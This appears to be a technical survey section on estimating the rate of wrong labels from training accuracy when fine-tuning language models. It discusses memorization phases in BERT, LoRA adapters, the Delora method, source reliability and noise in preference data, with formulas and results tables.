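A model's prior knowledge can expose wrong labels before fine-tuning, but only if the model answers in the expected form. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), Qwen2-0.5B correctly classified 70.0% of Yelp reviews as positive or negative before fine-tuning, and 94.4% after fine-tuning on correct labels. The larger Llama-2 7B went from 1.1% to 94.1%. It could probably already recognize a positive review and only had to learn which words to answer with. *A* can therefore be close to zero on a perfectly labelled dataset until the model has had a little training.

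Prior knowledge can also hide wrong labels if the model shares the misconception behind them. This is a particular risk when another language model wrote the labels. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3-70b to label a dataset of relations between words, and about half of the labels were wrong. Most errors were confusions between related classes, and three language models made similar ones. A model fine-tuned on such labels might agree with many of the wrong ones from the first step, which would make the estimate of *r* too low. The paper did not measure the order in which a model fits these labels.

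Short training leaves few points on the curve, but in the first epoch *A* can measure accuracy on unseen examples if the trainer records each prediction just before the model trains on that example. Memorization then can't raise *A* unless the dataset contains duplicates. Predictions from the second half of the epoch are more useful, because the model has learned the task by then.

When answers are free text, a model has almost no chance of producing a particular wrong answer by accident, so *M* starts near zero. But *a* may be far below 1. If a model can solve 60% of the correctly labelled maths problems and 5% of the recorded answers are wrong, *A* is 0.57, and using 1 − *A* as the estimate of the noise rate gives 0.43 instead of 0.05. As with images, correcting this requires measuring *a* separately.

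The comparison also has to use final answers, since two correct solutions can differ in every sentence. Counting correctly predicted words doesn't work, because the model sees the preceding words of the recorded answer at each step. If a 100-word solution has one wrong number, the model might predict the other 99 words correctly and get an accuracy of 0.99 on a wrong answer.

### Three phases in BERT

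Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned the pretrained model BERT to find names of people, places and organizations in news text. They randomly permuted up to 50% of the labels and observed three phases:

1. In the fitting phase, scores on the training and validation sets rose quickly.
2. In the settling phase, both scores stayed nearly level for several epochs.
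3. In the memorization phase, the training score rose again and the validation score fell.

During the settling phase, BERT matched the wrong labels less often than random guessing would. With 30% noise, its validation score in this phase was only 0.9% lower than without noise. The phase became shorter as the noise rate increased.

A level stretch in the training curve is a convenient time to measure *A*, because finding it requires no held-out labels. Pretraining seems necessary for this settling phase, since the same network had none when it started with random weights. But pretraining isn't sufficient. A pretrained image network began to memorize immediately when Tänzer and colleagues fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10.

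They also divided the training examples into two clusters by loss, which identified the wrong labels with an F1 score above 90% in all their experiments. With a score that high, the number of flagged labels must be between 82% and 122% of the true number of wrong labels, so at *r* = 0.3 the estimate would be between 0.25 and 0.37. As with mixture models of the loss, the result depends on when in training the losses are measured. In *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), BERT's losses on correct and wrong labels separated early under 40% pair-flip noise, then grew more similar.

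BERT did poorly on rare classes. It needed about 25 examples of a class before it predicted that class at all, and about 100 before its performance leveled off. If a class had only 20 examples, all its correct labels would therefore count as errors in the settling phase.

### Wrong answers alongside a general rule

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to a general rule when a language model memorizes exceptions to it. They trained small language models from scratch, so their results don't show the effect of pretraining. In one task, the models added two four-digit numbers, and 5% of the 40,000 training examples had wrong sums. Each wrong sum differed from the true one in every digit, and the researchers measured accuracy on the first digit.

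By step 4,000, after about 200 epochs, the model gave the true first digit for nearly all of the wrongly labelled sums. After step 5,000 it began to give the wrong digits recorded in the labels instead, and by the end of training it had memorized almost all of them. If it did equally well on the correctly labelled sums at step 4,000, *A* was about 0.95 and 1 − *A* gave the right noise rate.

By contrast, small networks trained on modular arithmetic can fit wrong labels first. One likely reason for the difference is that ordinary sums of similar numbers usually have the same first digit, so learning one correctly labelled example helps the model fit others.

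Accuracy on new sums remained nearly perfect after memorization, so no one could have told from validation accuracy that *A* had become useless. The model also still calculated the true sum for examples whose wrong answer it had memorized. In the second-to-last layer, Du and colleagues could read off the true first digit for about half of these examples and the wrong one for about 10%. In the last layer, they could read off the true digit for about 0% and the wrong one for about 100%.

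The other task consisted of questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" When the researchers removed the mentor's identity from the model's internal state, the model also became worse at recalling memorized wrong answers. It wouldn't have needed the mentor's identity to recall a stored answer, so memorization had changed the result of the general rule without replacing the rule. Comparing labels with the answers in earlier layers might therefore reveal the wrong ones even after memorization, but a method that recovers only half of the true digits is too inaccurate to measure a noise rate of 5%.

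### Label noise in larger models

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compares wrong labels with errors in the input text. It covers three models and three tasks: reviews and question answering, with 10,000 training examples each, and English–French translation, with 20,000. A wrong label was the opposite rating for a review, an answer to a different question, or an unrelated French sentence. Most runs lasted two or three epochs. The table gives scores on clean test data, using accuracy for reviews, word overlap (F1) for question answering, and similarity to a reference translation (BLEU) for translation. The last column gives scores after training with grammar mistakes added to 40% of the inputs.

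| Task and model | Correct labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong | 40% with grammar mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 91.4 |
| Reviews, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.3 |
| Reviews, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 35.7 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 70.6 |
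| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 86.5 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.7 |

Wrong labels did far more harm than grammar mistakes. But they hardly affected the larger models in translation, perhaps because unrelated French sentences have little in common and their gradients largely cancel. When there are only two possible ratings and 40% of the labels are wrong, the true label is only 20 percentage points more common than the wrong one. Cancellation can't be the whole explanation, because the wrong answers in question answering were also random and Qwen2 lost 18 points there.

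Results at high noise rates also vary greatly between runs. Three further Llama-2 runs on reviews with 40% wrong labels differed only in their random seed, but their accuracies were 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. If training accuracy varies as much, one run isn't enough to rank two sources at such noise rates. GPT-2's accuracy also depended on which labels were changed. The 75.5% came from changing the labels of especially influential examples, while changing randomly chosen ones gave 82.3%.

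The study reports test scores but no training accuracy, so it doesn't show whether 1 − *A* would have matched the noise rates in any of these runs.

### Accuracy before memorization

When a classifier predicts the observed label, we can't tell from the prediction alone whether it has memorized that label. Memorization is easier to detect in a language model fine-tuned on worked solutions, because a model that has memorized a solution reproduces its wording. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) used this in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* to measure how well a model solves its training problems before it memorizes their solutions.

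After each epoch *t*, they have the model answer each training problem several times and record acc<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*), the share of answers to problem *i* with the right final result. They also calculate the perplexity of the recorded solution, which for a solution of *n* tokens is

$$\text{ppl}_i(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\ln P_t(\text{solution}_i)\right)$$

A model that gives every token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one that is certain of every token has a perplexity of 1. The problem counts as memorized once the perplexity is at or below a threshold *p*. After *m* epochs, its pre-memorization accuracy is

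$$\min\left\{\max_{t\le m}\;\text{acc}_i(t)\,\mathbf{1}\left[\text{ppl}_i(t)>p\right],\;\; \text{acc}_i(m)\right\}$$

Suppose the accuracy on a problem is 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 after the first, second and third epochs, and the model has memorized the solution by the third. The score is 0.6. The second term in the formula lowers the score if the model later gets worse at the problem.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the maths datasets GSM8K and MATH, varying the learning rate, dataset size and number of epochs. The average score over the training set was close to test accuracy, with an *R*² of 0.88 to 0.97. Ordinary training accuracy was a poor predictor, because several models reached nearly 100% on the training problems but differed widely in test accuracy.

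Kang and colleagues did not test wrong labels, so their score measured how difficult the problems were for the model. If a fraction *r* of the recorded answers were wrong, the average score should fall to about (1 − *r*) times the test accuracy on verified problems of the same kind. With a test accuracy of 0.60 and an average score of 0.57, *r* would be 0.05. But they choose *p* to make the average score match the test accuracy. Anyone estimating *r* would have to set *p* on a verified dataset first, or the choice of *p* could hide the drop caused by wrong answers.

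Kang and colleagues have already used the score to choose data, but they added variations of low-scoring problems instead of filtering those problems out. They selected problems that scored below 0.75 and had a GPT model write new versions of them. This method needed half as many examples as random selection to reach the same test accuracy on GSM8K, and two thirds as many on the easier MATH problems.

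On a noisy dataset, the same rule would select a disproportionate share of mislabelled problems. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recorded answers are wrong, and the model scores high on 60% of the correctly labelled problems and low on the rest of the dataset, including all 50 mislabelled problems. The low-scoring group then contains 380 correct answers and 50 wrong ones. If the new versions of these problems keep the recorded answers, 12% of the new versions will have wrong answers, compared with 5% of the original dataset.

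### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the cost of fine-tuning by freezing each original weight matrix *W* and training a small addition to it:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + UV$$

If *W* has *d*<sub>1</sub> rows and *d*<sub>2</sub> columns, *U* is a *d*<sub>1</sub> × *k* matrix and *V* is a *k* × *d*<sub>2</sub> matrix, where the rank *k* is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

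*Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning of BERT. It used SST-5, a set of film-review sentences in five classes, with 60% of the labels made wrong by symmetric noise. The best test accuracy during training was almost the same, at 48.2% with LoRA and 47.9% with full fine-tuning. The average test accuracy over the last few epochs was 46.1% with LoRA and 35.5% with full fine-tuning. LoRA's advantage was thus mainly that it memorized less.

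LoRA also fitted the correct labels less well when wrong ones were present, so *a* was probably lower as well as *M*. *A* would stay informative for longer, but 1 − *A* would overestimate *r*. SST-5 is hard even without added noise. LoRA reached a test accuracy of only 53.6% on it, so 1 − *A* from the first epoch would suggest that about half the labels were wrong.

Limited capacity is one explanation for the reduced memorization. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) proves that a single adapted matrix can't produce every possible set of outputs if the number of examples exceeds *k*(*d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub> − *k*). This limit rarely applies, though. It is about 65,500 in the example above, far more than the 10,000 reviews in the 2026 noise study, and models usually have adapters in many layers.

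A difference in speed is more plausible, because training first uses an adapter's few available directions to fit the patterns that many examples share. Steele also analyses timing and concludes that a lower rank delays memorization. But the formula for when memorization starts gives a time inversely proportional to the strength of the weakest shared pattern that the adapter can represent. A lower rank leaves out the weaker patterns, so the formula, taken literally, predicts an earlier start.

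LoRA offers little protection against wrong labels if training ends before memorization has much effect. After three epochs of training on reviews with 40% of the labels wrong, GPT-2 reached 73.9% accuracy with LoRA and 75.5% with full fine-tuning.

Differences in memorization between adapters can also identify wrong labels. Steele trains a low-rank and a high-rank adapter on the same data and flags labels that have a much lower loss with the high-rank one. On AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the method had an F1 score of 91.1%. The method works only after the high-rank adapter has started to memorize, when training accuracy is no longer a good measure of label quality.

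*Weed Out, Then Harvest* (Yuan, Chen and Zhang, 2025) introduces Delora, a method that trains a "clean" adapter and a "noisy" one. A penalty on weight changes grows over time for the clean adapter and shrinks for the noisy one. The clean adapter therefore learns mostly early, when the model is fitting correct labels, and the noisy adapter learns mostly late. Delora accepts a label if its loss is lower with the clean adapter than with the noisy one.

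The detector also trains on examples with correct labels and examples with wrong ones. The correct labels are those that match the answers of GPT-4o, a larger language model, and the wrong ones are made by replacing labels at random. The next table gives estimates of *r* calculated from the reported precision and recall for Llama 3.1 8B under symmetric noise. Trec contains questions sorted by the type of answer expected, and SST-2 is a two-class version of SST-5.

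| Dataset | Estimate at *r* = 0.2 | Estimate at *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trec | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| SST-5 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| SST-2 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

All six estimates are too high, because Delora wrongly rejects more labels than it wrongly accepts. At least 96% of the labels it accepted in these tests were correct, so it is better at selecting training data than at measuring noise.

Its lead over the small-loss rule is hard to interpret. At *r* = 0.4, about 60% of the labels the rule selected were correct, which is what random selection would achieve. Tänzer and colleagues reliably identified wrong labels from losses alone, so the rule may have been applied too late in training or with poor settings.

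### Learned trust in sources

A language model can learn that one source is more reliable than another without this showing in its training curve. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights on statements that assigned random aliases to famous people, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which named its source. The training data also contained questions about the aliases, with answers that agreed with every statement from one source and contradicted every statement from the other.

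The model then trained on new statements from both sources, this time without any questions. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new aliases better if the statement came from the previously reliable source. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it increased with model size and with how well a source's name predicted whether its statements were correct.

Yet the training losses on the two sources' statements were essentially identical in both stages. An alias is arbitrary, so a false statement about it is no harder to memorize than a true one, and can be identified as false only by comparing it with other documents. Training accuracy would therefore have rated the two sources as equally reliable, even when one was always wrong.

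The test questions did show a difference, but using them to rank sources would require verified answers. The measure also had an unexplained flaw. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly whom an alias stood for, it did better on statements from a source it had never seen before than on statements from the reliable source.

### Preference data

Many language models also train on human preferences. An annotator compares two responses to the same request, and a reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. Its training accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks as the annotator did. Because the label has two possible values, 1 − *A* seems a natural way to compare preference datasets. The argument for this use is theoretical, since none of the fine-tuning experiments described above trained a reward model.

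The main difficulty is that people can honestly disagree. If 70% of annotators would prefer the first response, a perfect reward model matches only 70% of their labels on that pair, although nobody has made a mistake. Let *c* be the share of honest labels that go against the majority, and let careless annotators reverse a fraction *r* of all labels at random. If a reward model has learned every majority preference and memorized nothing, the formula for confused classes under pair-flip noise applies again:

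$$1 - A = r + c\,(1-2r)$$

Suppose one dataset contains mostly clear-cut pairs, with *c* = 0.05, and 10% of its labels are reversed. Its estimated noise rate is 0.14. A second dataset has no reversed labels but contains more contested pairs, with *c* = 0.20, and its estimated noise rate is 0.20, higher than that of the dataset with reversed labels.

Collecting several votes on each pair doesn't separate mistakes from real differences in preference, because a careless vote looks the same as an honest minority vote. Showing some pairs to the same annotator twice would help, since people should mostly repeat a real preference but not a mistake. Comparing datasets is safer if annotators with similar tastes judged the same pairs, because *c* is then similar for both.
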